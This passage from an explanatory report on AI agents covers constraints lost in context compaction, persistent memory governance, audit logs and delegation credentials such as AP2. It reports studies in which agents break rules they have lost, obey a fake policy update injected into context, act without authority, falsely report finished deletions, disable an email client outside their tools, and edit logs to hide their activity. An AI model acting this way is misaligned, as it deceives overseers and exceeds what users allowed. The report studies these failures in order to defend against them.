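| Summary of the history that contained the constraint | 31.8% |
| Summary with the constraint added after it | 99.7% |

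After compaction, the model behaved almost as if it had never received the constraint. The last row shows that it could follow the constraint when reminded. It even did better with a summary and a fresh reminder than with the full history, where 100,000 tokens of other material separated the instruction from the test.

Users can make a constraint slightly more likely to survive summarisation. In the tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt kept 36% of constraints from the beginning of a history, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end. Introducing a constraint with "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 24% to 38%. Repeating it also helped, but most of the gain came within the first ten repetitions.

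### Frontier models keep their scores but lose rules

Salle and colleagues tested more capable models on longer work, including replicating research papers and rebuilding software from scratch. They varied the point at which the harness compacted the history, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The two GPT models in the main comparison went through 15 to 28 compactions per run on average at the earliest setting, and two or fewer at the latest.

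Early compaction barely changed task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, did worse on one of the three benchmarks, with its score for replicating papers falling from about 0.60 to 0.38.

The summaries preserved the rules less well than the scores. The software task had three rules: do not copy the original program, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65, even though the summary prompt contained an explicit request for constraints that should persist. Models differed widely, with an average of 0.51 rules missing per summary for Claude Opus 4.6, 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

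Salle and colleagues attribute the contrast to where the information is stored. An agent that forgets its progress can reread its own files, but a rule from the opening message may exist nowhere else. A benchmark that scores only the finished work will not detect that the rule was lost. *CompAct-Bench* (2026), another test of compaction, repeats the agent's original instruction before it continues, so it cannot detect the loss of a rule in that instruction.

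Because real users add instructions as they go, Salle and colleagues took 44 coding sessions from logs collected by Baumann and colleagues and checked whether each of 269 user constraints appeared in the next summary. Overall, 81% did. The summaries dropped 6.2% of feature requirements, which describe what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of limits on what the agent may do or change. The last two rates come from small samples, with only 39 instructions about how to work, but a second AI judge found the same broad pattern.

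### Does a lost rule lead to a broken one?

A missing rule does no harm if it never becomes relevant again. In the coding sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 dropped rules that came up again (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%). In the software task, they broke dropped rules in 0.6% of cases and preserved rules in 0.3%. Both differences could easily be due to chance, and Salle and colleagues do not claim that dropping rules caused the violations. In most of the runs where Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule, it had already broken one before the first compaction.

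*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) offers stronger evidence of cause and effect. Each scenario begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After a series of harmless tasks, the user asks for something that would break it. Seven models never broke a rule while the rule remained in their full history. After one compaction, they did so in 30% of episodes, with rates from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. The rate was 47% when no rule was given, so losing a rule from the history removed much of its effect.

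Chen also edited the summaries directly. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of episodes when its summary omitted the rule, and in none when Chen put it back. The model also obeyed the rule in a long history without compaction, so length alone did not explain the failures.

The model that wrote the summary affected rule-breaking more than the model that acted on it. DeepSeek broke rules in 93% of episodes when it worked from its own summaries but only 13% when it worked from GLM's. GLM broke them in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A company that chooses a careful model for its agent could therefore lose much of the benefit if another model writes the summaries.

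Chen's higher rates are consistent with Salle and colleagues' weak result because all of Chen's scenarios end in a request to break the rule. In the coding sessions, about half the dropped constraints never came up again. Chen also used very short summaries. As the limit tightened from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%. The 30% figure shows what can happen when an agent is asked to break a rule it has lost, but it does not estimate how often agents break rules in daily use.

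Compaction raised violations of an organisation's own rules, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of widely shared safety norms, such as not deleting a production database, by only 6 points. Models have learned to refuse many actions that break these norms, even without an instruction. But a model can't learn from training that a particular user wants to approve each deletion, so a request like Yue's depends on the context.

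### Ways to keep an instruction

The simplest change is to add a request for the user's constraints to the summary prompt, but this is not enough. When Wang and colleagues added such a request to Anthropic's prompt, retention of constraints in long chats rose from 1% to 25% with one model and from 3% to 38% with another.

#### A separate list of constraints

Wang and colleagues had more success when they stored lasting instructions separately from the summary. After every user message, a small model checks whether the message contains such an instruction and, if so, adds it to a list outside the history. After each compaction, the harness attaches the list to the summary. The lists contained 90% to 95% of the constraints, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

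The small model still failed to record about 12% of constraints on actions, such as limits on sending emails or deleting files. It is also prompted to ignore instructions that apply only to the current task and to leave out uncertain cases. "Don't act until I tell you to" could be read as either a lasting rule or part of one task, and the inbox experiment did not include the list. If users could see the list and add to it, they could add any missing instructions.

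Chen tested a similar method, which reinserts each rule word for word after compaction. Violations fell to zero, and in a separate test agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. But the method works only for rules that the harness can extract and quote, so it doesn't cover anything the user considered too obvious to write down.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose a check on each new summary. A model looks for every constraint on the list, and ordinary software blocks or repairs the summary if one is missing. The check catches an omission before the agent acts on the summary, but it cannot detect the loss of a constraint that was never added to the list.

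#### Keeping the original words

A harness can also keep the user's messages verbatim instead of summarising them. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, quotes documentation that said one form of compaction did this. OpenAI's current guide says only that the result can include items from the earlier history. The summary is encrypted and not meant for people to read, so a user cannot check whether it still contains a rule.

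This approach suits tasks in which the user writes one request and the agent does the rest. It saves less space in a long conversation, where the user's own messages take up more of the history. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes the option of keeping only the most recent turns word for word, but this would not protect an instruction given at the start of a task.

Shah and Kathrotia suggest replacing old tool results with placeholders instead of summarising them. They infer from earlier studies that constraints are lost because the history is rewritten, not because it is shortened. Wang and colleagues' results only partly support this, since keeping only the last five turns involved no rewriting and still lost nearly every constraint. Placeholders help because they remove the bulky tool results and leave the user's messages intact.

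Anthropic recommends that Claude Code users put rules that must survive compaction in the CLAUDE.md file in the project's main folder. The harness reloads this file after compaction. Rules that load only when the agent opens certain files become part of the history, so compaction summarises them with everything else. A reloaded rule is still an instruction that the model may not follow.

#### Rules enforced outside the context

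A permission rule that blocks the tool is the strongest of these protections against an irreversible action, because it works whatever the summary contains. But such a rule could not easily enforce "check the primary source first" or "restate my question before you answer", and instructions about how to work are among those that summaries drop most often. The agent may also waste time attempting blocked actions if the summary leaves out that the user has forbidden them.

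#### Earlier compaction

Summaries of shorter histories lose less. In Wang and colleagues' tool-use test, retention reached about 90% for histories of 10,000 tokens, compared with at most 36% for the open-weight models at 100,000. Claude Code lets users set automatic compaction to start earlier.

An agent that compacts every 10,000 tokens will compact about ten times over 100,000 tokens. If a constraint had an independent 90% chance of surviving each compaction, it would survive all ten only about 35% of the time, which is no better than one late compaction. The real figure could be higher, because a rule that survives one summary may be more likely to survive the next. Still, losses built up in Chen's tests, where violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction. Wang and colleagues measured single compactions and did not test whether starting earlier helps over a whole session.

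### Instructions that have expired or been withdrawn

Keeping every instruction forever creates a different problem, because some stop applying. Wang and colleagues define a side constraint as one that applies until the user changes or withdraws it, or until the situation it covers has ended. But their method only adds instructions to the list. The small model uses the existing entries to avoid duplicates, and the researchers describe no step for removing entries.

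Suppose a user tells an agent to wait before deleting anything and later approves its whole list of suggestions. If the next summary omits the approval, the harness will still reinsert the instruction to wait, and the agent will ask again, which takes the user a minute to answer. An outdated permission is more dangerous. A user might say "don't ask me to confirm, just do it" while the agent is tidying test files, then tell it to start asking again when it moves on to real ones. The harness would reinsert both instructions, and an agent that followed the first could delete something the user wanted to keep.

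A stored rule can also look valid after it has been replaced. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) studies cases where a later record replaces a rule but the stored note stays the same. The agent discovers the change only if it checks the archive.

A better list would record when the user gave each instruction, which task it covers and what would end it. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) describes a system for engineering work that attaches similar conditions to the rules and data behind each decision. If an administrator withdraws a set of rules during a job, the job may continue in isolation when that is safe, but nobody can use its output under the old rules. An inbox agent could likewise finish its list of suggestions after the user changed the rules, then check it against the new rules before deleting anything.

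The harness must also check who is cancelling a rule. Chen placed a fake "operator policy update" in the agent's recent context, presented as a replacement for the reinserted rules. Violations rose from 0% to 17%, and labelling the rules as impossible to override in conversation reduced this only to 10%. Chen concludes that a genuine cancellation has to arrive through a trusted channel outside the text the model reads. This could be a button in the agent's settings, provided the agent could not press it.

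## What an agent may remember between sessions

An instruction that survives compaction still disappears when the session ends, unless the agent saves it. Persistent memory is information that an agent stores and can use in later sessions. It saves people from explaining their preferences again, but a remark made during one task can affect a different task months later, when the user has forgotten it.

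Suppose a user tells an agent that orders lunch and answers email, "No gluten until 14 March, I have a hospital test that day." The sentence contains a preference, an end date and a piece of health information. A user or designer can set a limit at each stage of its life in memory:

| Stage | What happens | Possible limit | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The agent picks out something to keep | Categories it never stores | Keep the diet, leave out the hospital test |
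| Storage | The software saves it | Separation by project or person, and an expiry date | File it under meals until 14 March |
| Merging | The software combines it with other notes | Keep the source and conditions | Do not shorten it to "gluten-free" |
| Recall | The software adds it to a later prompt | Use only for certain purposes | Use it to order lunch, not in emails to colleagues |
| Correction | The user changes it | Update everything that depends on it | Move the end date if the hospital moves the test |
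| Deletion | The user removes it | Remove summaries derived from it | Also delete a note that the user has stomach trouble |

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works and finds that they focus more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing it or giving it up.

### Who decides what to store

ChatGPT can save a memory when the user asks it to, or without being asked when it predicts that a detail may be useful later. Two studies measured how often each happens, using chat histories donated by users.

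Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries. Their software searched the user message before each save for terms such as "remember", "save" and "forget", and found such a term in only 84 cases. ChatGPT therefore created 96% of the entries without a detected command. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, applied a similar test to 7,051 memory updates from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and classed 95.36% as automatic.

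Both figures depend on how well the software detects commands. The terms Dash and colleagues list are all English, but 60% of their participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so a save requested in Italian could be counted as automatic. Zaman and Hoque searched for phrases in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and allowed near matches to catch misspellings. Their similar result suggests that language was not the main reason for the high share. Both studies may still have missed some requests, because they checked only the message just before the save, and a clear request such as "from now on, use metric units" contains none of the terms either study gives as examples.

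Word matching can also mistake other messages for commands. A question about where to store wine contains a listed word, and Zaman and Hoque found that looser matching would have counted "do you remember the news?" as a command. Still, missed commands are unlikely to overturn the result. If each study had detected only one in five real commands and had no false positives, more than three-quarters of the entries would still be automatic.

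Users may welcome some of the memories ChatGPT saves automatically, such as a note that they are vegetarian. Zaman and Hoque see a conflict between automatic saving and OpenAI's statement that users are "in control of what ChatGPT remembers", but OpenAI's documentation, as Dash and colleagues quote it, also says that ChatGPT may save useful details "without you needing to ask".

Sensitive information is a bigger problem for OpenAI, because the same documentation says that ChatGPT is trained not to remember it proactively. Dash and colleagues used a language model to label the entries and found that 7%, or about 144, contained data on subjects such as health or religion, to which EU law gives special protection. Even if all 84 detected commands had concerned such data, about 60 sensitive entries would have had no detected command. The labels are rough, since the model agreed with human annotators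 only 74% of the time.

Fifty-two percent of the entries described the user's emotions, wishes, beliefs or other mental states. One recorded a fear of failure in career decisions. A list of protected data might not cover that, and many people would hesitate to tell an employer about it.

Both studies describe ChatGPT's older memory system. OpenAI has since introduced "dreaming", a background process that builds up memory from many conversations. A memory may then have no single source message to check for a command, so users who want a say in what is remembered need controls that work without such a message.

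### Controls in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

All three products have memory switched on unless the user opts out, according to Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, an audit from June and July 2026. The researchers followed each company's official instructions for deleting data. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, describe the other controls:

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
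|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Memory on | Memory on | Memory on |
| Turn memory off altogether | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep one conversation out of memory | Temporary Chat | Incognito Chat | Temporary Chat |
| Delete past conversations | "Delete all chats" in the data controls | Select all chats and delete them | Delete activity for "All time" |
| Delete stored memories | "Delete all" under saved memories | Delete entries under "Manage memory" | The auditors could not find the documented option |

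Xu and colleagues point out that switching memory off loses the useful memories too, and that a temporary chat protects only people who know before they start that they will say something private. Anyone who realises it later has to find and delete the resulting memory by hand.

Finding it can be difficult, because the list of memories in the settings may be incomplete. Jarin and colleagues invented two people with 83 personal attributes, such as age, income and medical history. They mentioned these to five agents in ordinary tasks without asking the agents to remember anything. They then deleted the chats, checked the list of memories and asked the agents what they knew:

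| | Attributes on the list or disclosed when asked | Attributes on the list |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% |
| Replika, a companion chatbot | 59.0% | 38.6% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 39.8% | 0% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% |

Jarin and colleagues attribute the gap to internal memory that users can't see. Some of the answers may instead have come from chats that the companies had not yet fully erased. Either way, a user who checked only the list would have missed much of what the agent could still repeat.

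Pasted text can also add to memory by accident. When the researchers pasted in notes or emails containing words such as "remember" and asked only for a summary or a rewrite, the share of attributes stored rose by 25 percentage points in Copilot, 16 in Claude, 11 in Gemini and 4 in ChatGPT.

### Rules about what never to store

A standing rule could cover this gap by naming whole categories in advance. To find out which categories people would choose, Xu and colleagues asked 146 users about things they had told an AI and later wanted it to forget, then sorted the 179 reported incidents into 15 categories. Some match the usual legal lists, but others, such as emotionally vulnerable experiences and taboo activities, do not. The study recruited only people who had wanted something forgotten, so it can't show how common the wish is.

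The researchers then built FENCE, which lets users pick categories and keeps any conversation that touches on them out of memory, unless the user makes an exception. The agent can still use the information in the current conversation. Fifteen participants found this easier to understand and trust than deleting memories afterwards. But because FENCE excludes the whole conversation, if a user mentioned an illness while discussing a holiday, the agent wouldn't remember their preferred airline from that chat either.

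Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*, measured how well software can follow such rules. They wrote 96 one-sentence facts, eight in each of 12 categories such as health, finance and pets, and 12 policies that each prohibited one category. They tested every fact under every policy, which gave 96 prohibited cases and 1,056 permitted ones. A language model read the policy and decided whether to store each fact, and the researchers then searched the memory for it:

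| | Prohibited facts recalled | Permitted facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| No policy enforced | Up to 100% | 100% |
| Policy enforced | Up to 15.63% | 84.47% |

The figures for prohibited facts are upper limits because they include every fact the policy failed to block, whether or not the search found it. The 100% is probably still accurate, since the system without a policy found all the same facts in the permitted cases.

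The policies kept at least 81 prohibited facts out of memory but also lost 164 permitted ones. The loss looks large partly because the test contained 11 permitted facts for every prohibited one, though the ratio may be even higher in real conversations. Forgetting a pet's name is a minor loss for a user who wants no health information stored, but losing 15% of project details would be a serious fault for someone who relies on the agent to remember them.

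Real sentences are also harder to classify than these. "No gluten until 14 March, I have a hospital test that day" is about both food and health, but the tested software could only keep or drop the whole entry. Goel and colleagues suggest that a later version could remove one fact and store the rest.

### Keeping memories apart and letting them expire

A memory that is harmless in one project can cause problems in another. Ding and colleagues recommend recording which user, task, tool, group and period each stored item is for. This scope should not widen as the item passes through the system. Limiting scope matters even for trivial memories when several people share an account, because one person's details can appear in another's answers.

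Goel and colleagues argue that the memory system should enforce such limits, rather than the agents that use it. A person may connect many agents to the same memory, including ones they can't inspect, and if each agent enforced its own limits, the information would be only as safe as the least careful agent. An agent is also a poor judge of what it should be denied, since it will use whatever helps it finish the task. However, HEAMS tests only memories belonging to a single user, so it offers no evidence on how well software keeps different people's memories apart.

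An expiry date is the simplest limit on time, and it suits the gluten example because the user gave one. Most remarks come without a date. Kumar, Ba and Pan (2026), in *MemArchitect*, let memories fade instead, using a formula from flashcard software:

R = 1 / (1 + (19/9) × t/S)

The system estimates how retrievable a memory still is (R) from the time since the agent last used it (t) and the memory's stability (S), which grows with use. It may delete a memory once R falls below 0.3. A memory with a stability of 30 days reaches that point after about 33 days without use.

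Letting memories fade removes clutter but also loses facts that come up only once. With one small model, MemArchitect answered 27.1% of questions about time correctly, compared with 72.0% for a system that keeps everything. MemArchitect did better on open-ended questions, scoring 56.3% compared with the other system's 45.0%.

How often an agent uses a memory is a poor guide to how long some memories should last. A user's severe allergy may come up only once a year and still matter every time. But if a user once said that the agent may archive newsletters without asking, and the agent relies on that remark daily, each use makes the memory more stable even though the user has not confirmed the permission since. Permissions therefore need a fixed end date that use does not extend.

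### How merging can turn a remark into permission

Software often condenses conversations into short notes and merges them with what it has already stored. It can keep a claim but lose the limits on its use in the process. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this authority collapse.

In one example, a stored note reads "The user lives in Seattle". If the user said so, an agent may reasonably update the address in the user's profile. If the claim came from someone else's report, the agent should check first. The note is the same in both cases, so a later agent cannot tell which applies, even if the claim is true. Similarly, a note can record a free calendar slot as a decision to book it, or the assistant's suggestion as the user's own choice.

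The researchers built 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user stated the claim, and in the other it came from a source that did not authorise its use. They had seven language models write memories under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from widely used memory systems. Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions.

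That count is less alarming than it sounds, because a combination qualified if it upgraded just one claim out of 350. On average, the software stored 17.8% of the unauthorised claims with more authority than their source allowed, kept 8.2% with their limits intact, and left out the other 74.0%. About two-thirds of the claims it stored therefore lost their limits. The one combination without a collapse had stored none of the claims.

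Zhan and colleagues then gave agents a stored claim and a task that needed it, to see whether they would act:

| What the agent saw | Acted without authority | Completed the authorised version |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim and its source, described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim and an authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim, its source and a label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

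When agents were given only the claim, they acted about equally often whether or not they were authorised. Describing the claim's source in words helped only a little. The label worked much better because it states what the agent may do with the claim. An "authorised" claim can support an action. Someone has vouched for an "attested" claim, but that doesn't show what the user wants. An "unendorsed" claim is only background until the user approves it.

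The labels in that test were correct by design. In a full run from conversation to action, a model had to identify the message each memory came from, and software then labelled the memory according to the sender. With labels, unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 cases (16.9%) to none, and the agent completed about 40% of authorised tasks with or without them. Only 70 of the 350 cases had played no part in choosing the models. In those 70, unauthorised actions fell from ten to zero, so the true rate with labels could still be as high as about 4%.

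Labels alone work only if the agent obeys them, and one of the seven models, GPT-5.4 mini, still acted without authority 33% of the time when it saw the claim with a correct label. Software that checks the label before running a tool call would not rely on the model to obey it. The labels also depend on who sent a message, so an email that a user pastes in is treated as the user's own words. The pasted notes in Jarin and colleagues' audit would probably have been labelled "authorised".

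### Recalling a memory only where it belongs

The agent in the lunch example needs to know about gluten when it orders food. If it then writes to a colleague to move a meeting on 14 March, it should not mention the hospital. Forbidding the agent to store information would prevent the leak but also spoil the lunch order, so the limit has to apply when the agent recalls information.

Goel and colleagues tested this with 729 tasks in which an agent wrote a message using a store of personal details, only some of which suited the recipient. The published memory systems they tested disclosed something unsuitable in 62% to 72% of messages. The researchers then added a recall policy to MilaMem, their own prototype. A language model checked each retrieved memory and passed on sensitive details only if the task clearly needed them:

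| | Messages with a leak | Helpful messages | Helpful messages without a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 2.9% | 33.9% | 33.2% |
| MilaMem | 57.6% | 74.9% | 30.9% |
| MilaMem with a recall policy | 31.8% | 70.1% | 46.0% |

Without the policy, the agent with memory produced slightly fewer messages that were both helpful and safe than the agent without memory. The policy made it better than the agent without memory by this measure, but nearly a third of its messages still contained a leak. A person who sends such messages automatically would need a stricter rule, such as never using health details in email.

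Leaks of this kind also occur in a commercial product. Jarin and colleagues used adversarial prompts to get Gemini to send emails, and 59 of the 83 attributes appeared in at least one email, though nobody had mentioned them in that conversation. The leaked attributes included a home address and details of a miscarriage. Because the prompts were designed to draw out such details, the result shows that leaks are possible but not how often they happen.

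### Correcting and deleting memories

Correcting an agent's memory works only if everything that depends on the corrected fact is updated too. Goel and colleagues told agents about linked facts, asked them to change one, and then asked about facts that followed from it. For example, if a person changed employers, the agent would have to stop giving the old office address. None of the five memory systems succeeded in more than 3.7% of cases. The test was strict, because an answer that mentioned both the old and the new fact counted as a failure.

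Requests to forget a fact worked somewhat better, but only in two systems. MilaMem complied with 47% of them, Letta with 19% and the other three systems with none. The zeros are partly due to how the researchers connected the systems. Mem0, one of the three, can delete a record by its number, but the test had no way to use that function. The agents had also answered questions about each fact before being asked to forget it, and the software saved those answers, so a second copy may have survived. The same could easily happen when a user discusses a fact before asking the agent to forget it.

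Commercial products can also repeat information after a user has deleted everything. Jarin and colleagues removed all chats and stored memories as far as the settings allowed, waited 48 hours and questioned the agents again. The agents still gave the correct detail in some of their answers:

| | Answers that disclosed a deleted detail |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17.8% |
| Replika | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 10.4% |
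| Gemini | 3.7% |
| Claude | 2.1% |

The researchers chose unusual details to make lucky guesses less likely, but a guess about someone's relationship status can still be right. Asking the same questions on an account that had never received the details would show how many of these answers were guesses. A longer wait might also have lowered the rates, since the companies acknowledge that deletion can take time.

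A deletion can be incomplete because the software keeps several versions of the same information. The remark about the hospital may exist in the original chat, in a memory entry and in a profile that describes the user's health. MilaMem only hides a deleted memory from searches and keeps the text in a separate log. To delete information from summaries too, the software must record which memories went into each summary, so that it can remove the summary or rewrite it without them. Kumar and colleagues list this cascading deletion among MemArchitect's policies but have not built it yet. Even a complete cascade would leave copies in emails the agent has sent and in any action logs that a company keeps for audits.

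A user can't easily confirm a deletion by asking the agent. When Goel and colleagues asked agents to report what they had stored on a topic, the five systems scored between 66% and 84% for complete and accurate answers. An agent that doesn't mention the hospital test may have deleted it, or may only have failed to retrieve it for that question.

### Weighing useful memories against stale consent

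Memory is most useful when a task depends on facts about the user. On one set of questions about earlier conversations, Goel and colleagues' agent answered under 1% correctly without memory and 74% to 94% with it. On tasks where the agent could reuse experience from earlier problems, no memory system improved its score by more than 1.3 percentage points. The personal details that make memory useful are therefore often ones that people would not want an agent to include in an email where they don't belong.

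A memory can be accurate and still be unwelcome. Dash and colleagues judged that 84% of the ChatGPT entries were directly grounded in what the user had said, and the note about a fear of failure may well have been one of them. But a user who mentions a worry while asking for career advice has not agreed to let it shape every later answer.

An agent can also go on treating old memories as permission to act after the user's wishes have changed. Ding and colleagues note that a stored preference can silently fill in the details of a tool call, and that a months-old summary can override newer evidence because it matches the search better. The user sees only the result and may not know that a memory was involved.

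How long an agent should keep a memory depends on what happens if the memory is wrong. A preference for short replies can reasonably stay until the user changes it. Permission to delete mail without asking belongs in the agent's permission settings, where the user can see and withdraw it. The harness then does not have to infer the permission from an old conversation.

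## Tracing an agent's action back to a person

When a permission is stored in an agent's settings rather than its memory, people can also check afterwards what the user had allowed. They may need to do this if, for example, a mail agent deletes a client's message, because the mailbox looks the same whether the employee asked for the deletion, another agent requested it or the model made a mistake.

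### What has to be on record

Anyone investigating that deletion has to answer five questions, and the answers are hard to reconstruct if no software recorded them at the time:

| Question | What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | An identity that no other agent shares, plus the versions of the model and harness | Several agents on one account look alike |
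| For whom? | The principal's name | The trail ends at a machine or a department |
| Under which grant? | The limits in force at that moment | Nobody can tell overreach from a badly written limit |
| With what approval? | Who approved, when, and the exact action they saw | The user and the provider can each blame the other |
| With what effect? | What changed in the mailbox, account or file | A failed attempt looks like a completed action |

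A name alone does not identify an agent. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, point out that people can easily copy agents, and that someone could secretly swap the model behind a registered identity. They propose identifying an agent by a cryptographic key, a fingerprint of its model and measurements of its behaviour, and tying all three to a responsible person. Even just recording the model and harness would help, since GPT-5.6 Sol overreached at different rates in different harnesses.

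### Logs that the agent can edit

OpenClaw, the software that runs the agent, keeps daily logs. The agent is supposed to add entries without changing old ones, but it can modify any of its own files, including these logs and its operating instructions. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) used OpenClaw in *Agents of Chaos* to run six agents with email accounts, chat channels and almost unrestricted control of their own virtual machines. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents fail.

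In several cases, the agents reported finishing a task when the system's state showed they had not. Some reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client instead, without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone. If the only log is the agent's own reports, an investigator will find a record of a deletion that never happened.

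An independent log comes from software that the agent cannot change. The harness can record every tool call, but only the request and the reply. The best evidence of the effect usually comes from the service that carried out the action, such as the mail server. In *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026), Jai Dargan, chief executive of Hydden, argues that only an append-only record outside the agent's reach will survive an agent that edits the evidence of what it did. An agent in the AI Security Institute's July incident edited such evidence to make its earlier activity look harmless.

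Software can make such edits visible with a hash, a short code that it calculates from some data and that changes if anyone alters the data. Each log entry eᵢ gets a hash that also depends on the previous one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

If each log entry includes the hash of the previous one, changing an old entry changes every later hash. Someone still has to keep a copy of the latest hash outside the agent's reach, or the agent could recalculate the whole chain.

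### How a delegation credential works

A log shows what an agent did, but not whether anyone had authorised it. A delegation credential fills that gap. It is a verifiable record that a named principal gave a named agent certain powers for a certain time. Suppose Maya wants her mail agent to delete two messages she has picked from its list of suggestions:

| Part | In Maya's credential |
|---|---|
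| Issuer | Maya |
| Agent | The mail agent's public key |
| Permitted actions | Delete messages m17 and m42 |
| Start and end | 2:00 PM to 3:00 PM today |
| Signature | A code calculated from everything above with Maya's private key |

A private key is a secret number that lets its owner sign data, and the matching public key lets anyone check the signature. When the agent presents the credential, the mail service would:

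1. Check the signature against Maya's public key. If anyone had added a third message to the list, this check would fail.
2. Ask the agent to sign a fresh random number, to show that it holds the private key that matches the public key in the credential. A thief who had copied only the credential would fail here.
3. Check that the time is between 2:00 and 3:00 PM.
4. Check that the requested deletion is on the list.
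5. Look the credential up in a revocation registry, a list of credentials that their issuers have withdrawn early.

If every check passes, the service deletes the messages and stores the credential with the result. That entry covers most of the five questions.

Revocation works only as fast as services check the registry. If the mail service downloads a new copy every ten minutes, the agent may keep its power for up to ten minutes after Maya withdraws it. The credential expires at 3:00 PM even if the registry fails.

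Many organisations use blunter methods. Woollacott, in *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents*, reports a survey in which 49% of organisations disabled an agent's identity or revoked its tokens, 42% shut down its computing environment, and 33% changed its access rules in real time. Shutting down the environment stops the agent, but any token it has passed on may still work.

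### One purchase, from request to dispute

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases that agents make. The current specification is *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, working groups at the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, are continuing to develop the protocol.

AP2 calls its delegation credentials "mandates". A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which supplies the payment details. Each mandate starts out "open", with the user's conditions, and the agent later adds a "closed" version for one purchase.

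AP2's *Checkout Mandate* and AP2's *Payment Mandate* contain the data for a sample purchase of gold sneakers. Combined with the order of events in AP2's *Flow Examples*, it goes like this:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. They allow one pair of the sneakers, from one named shop, for at most $200. Both expire after an hour and contain the agent's public key.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code and not a language model, shows the mandates to the user, confirms the user's identity and signs them. The user can now leave.
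3. The agent fills a basket. The merchant signs a checkout for one pair in women's size 9, at $199, with 30-day returns.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for exactly that checkout. In the sample data it does so within 19 seconds of the user's approval.
5. The credential provider checks that $199 is within the $200 limit and that the money is going to the approved shop, then issues a payment token.
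6. The merchant checks that the checkout is the one it signed and contains one approved pair and nothing else. It then starts the payment.
7. The payment processor checks the payment mandate, and both companies return signed receipts.

Both closed mandates contain the hash of the merchant's signed checkout, which ties the $199 to those particular shoes. Two programs that arrange the same data differently can get different hashes, so UCP, the Universal Commerce Protocol for online shopping, requires a standard format.

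The merchant does not check the $200 limit and does not need to know it. This protects the user, since a merchant that knew the limit could raise its price to match.

AP2 also forbids agents to reuse an open mandate unless the previous attempt was rejected, so that the user doesn't end up buying the same thing twice. But this rule relies on the agent to comply, and AP2 treats agents as potential attackers. It would be safer for the credential provider to refuse a second payment under the same mandate.

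#### Checking the record

If the user disputes the purchase, an investigator recalculates the hash of the checkout, repeats the checks on both mandates and confirms that each receipt refers to the right one. If somebody had changed the price in the stored checkout to $189, the hashes would no longer match. The record settles some complaints better than others:

| Complaint | What the record shows |
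|---|---|
| "The shop charged more than I allowed" | The limit was $200 and the charge was $199 |
| "The shop sent the wrong shoes" | The merchant promised this model in size 9, but the record does not show what was in the box |
| "I never approved this" | Someone signed the open mandates with an accepted key |
| "I wanted size 8" | The agent bought an item on the approved list |

If a user denies approving a purchase, the strength of the signature as evidence depends on whose key made it. AP2 accepts a signature made with the user's own key or with the key of a trusted agent provider, and the label on the key in the sample purchase suggests that it belongs to a provider. A provider's signature proves only that the provider vouched for the user's consent, so it is good evidence for the merchant but much weaker in a dispute between the user and the provider.

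AP2 leaves the rules for deciding disputes, and for how long companies must keep the evidence, to others.

### Why a valid credential does not prove intent

The complaint about size shows that the checks cannot catch a mistake the user makes when approving a purchase. In the sample open mandate, the approved item's title is "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold", and the size appears only inside a long product code. If the trusted surface displayed only the title, a user who wears size 8 could approve the wrong size without noticing, and every later check would pass.

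In *ADRP*, a draft protocol for disputes between agents, Stone (2026) likewise notes that cryptographic checks can prove that an agent took certain actions, but not that those actions were what the principal wanted.

AP2 narrows the gap in two ways. The agent must state its interpretation of the user's purchase request before the user approves, and a merchant that is unsure can bring the user back to confirm. Both depend on the user reading carefully, which people often fail to do with approval prompts. A copy of the user's original request would help settle whether the agent or the user got the size wrong, but AP2 is designed to keep the content of users' prompts private.

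### When one agent delegates to another

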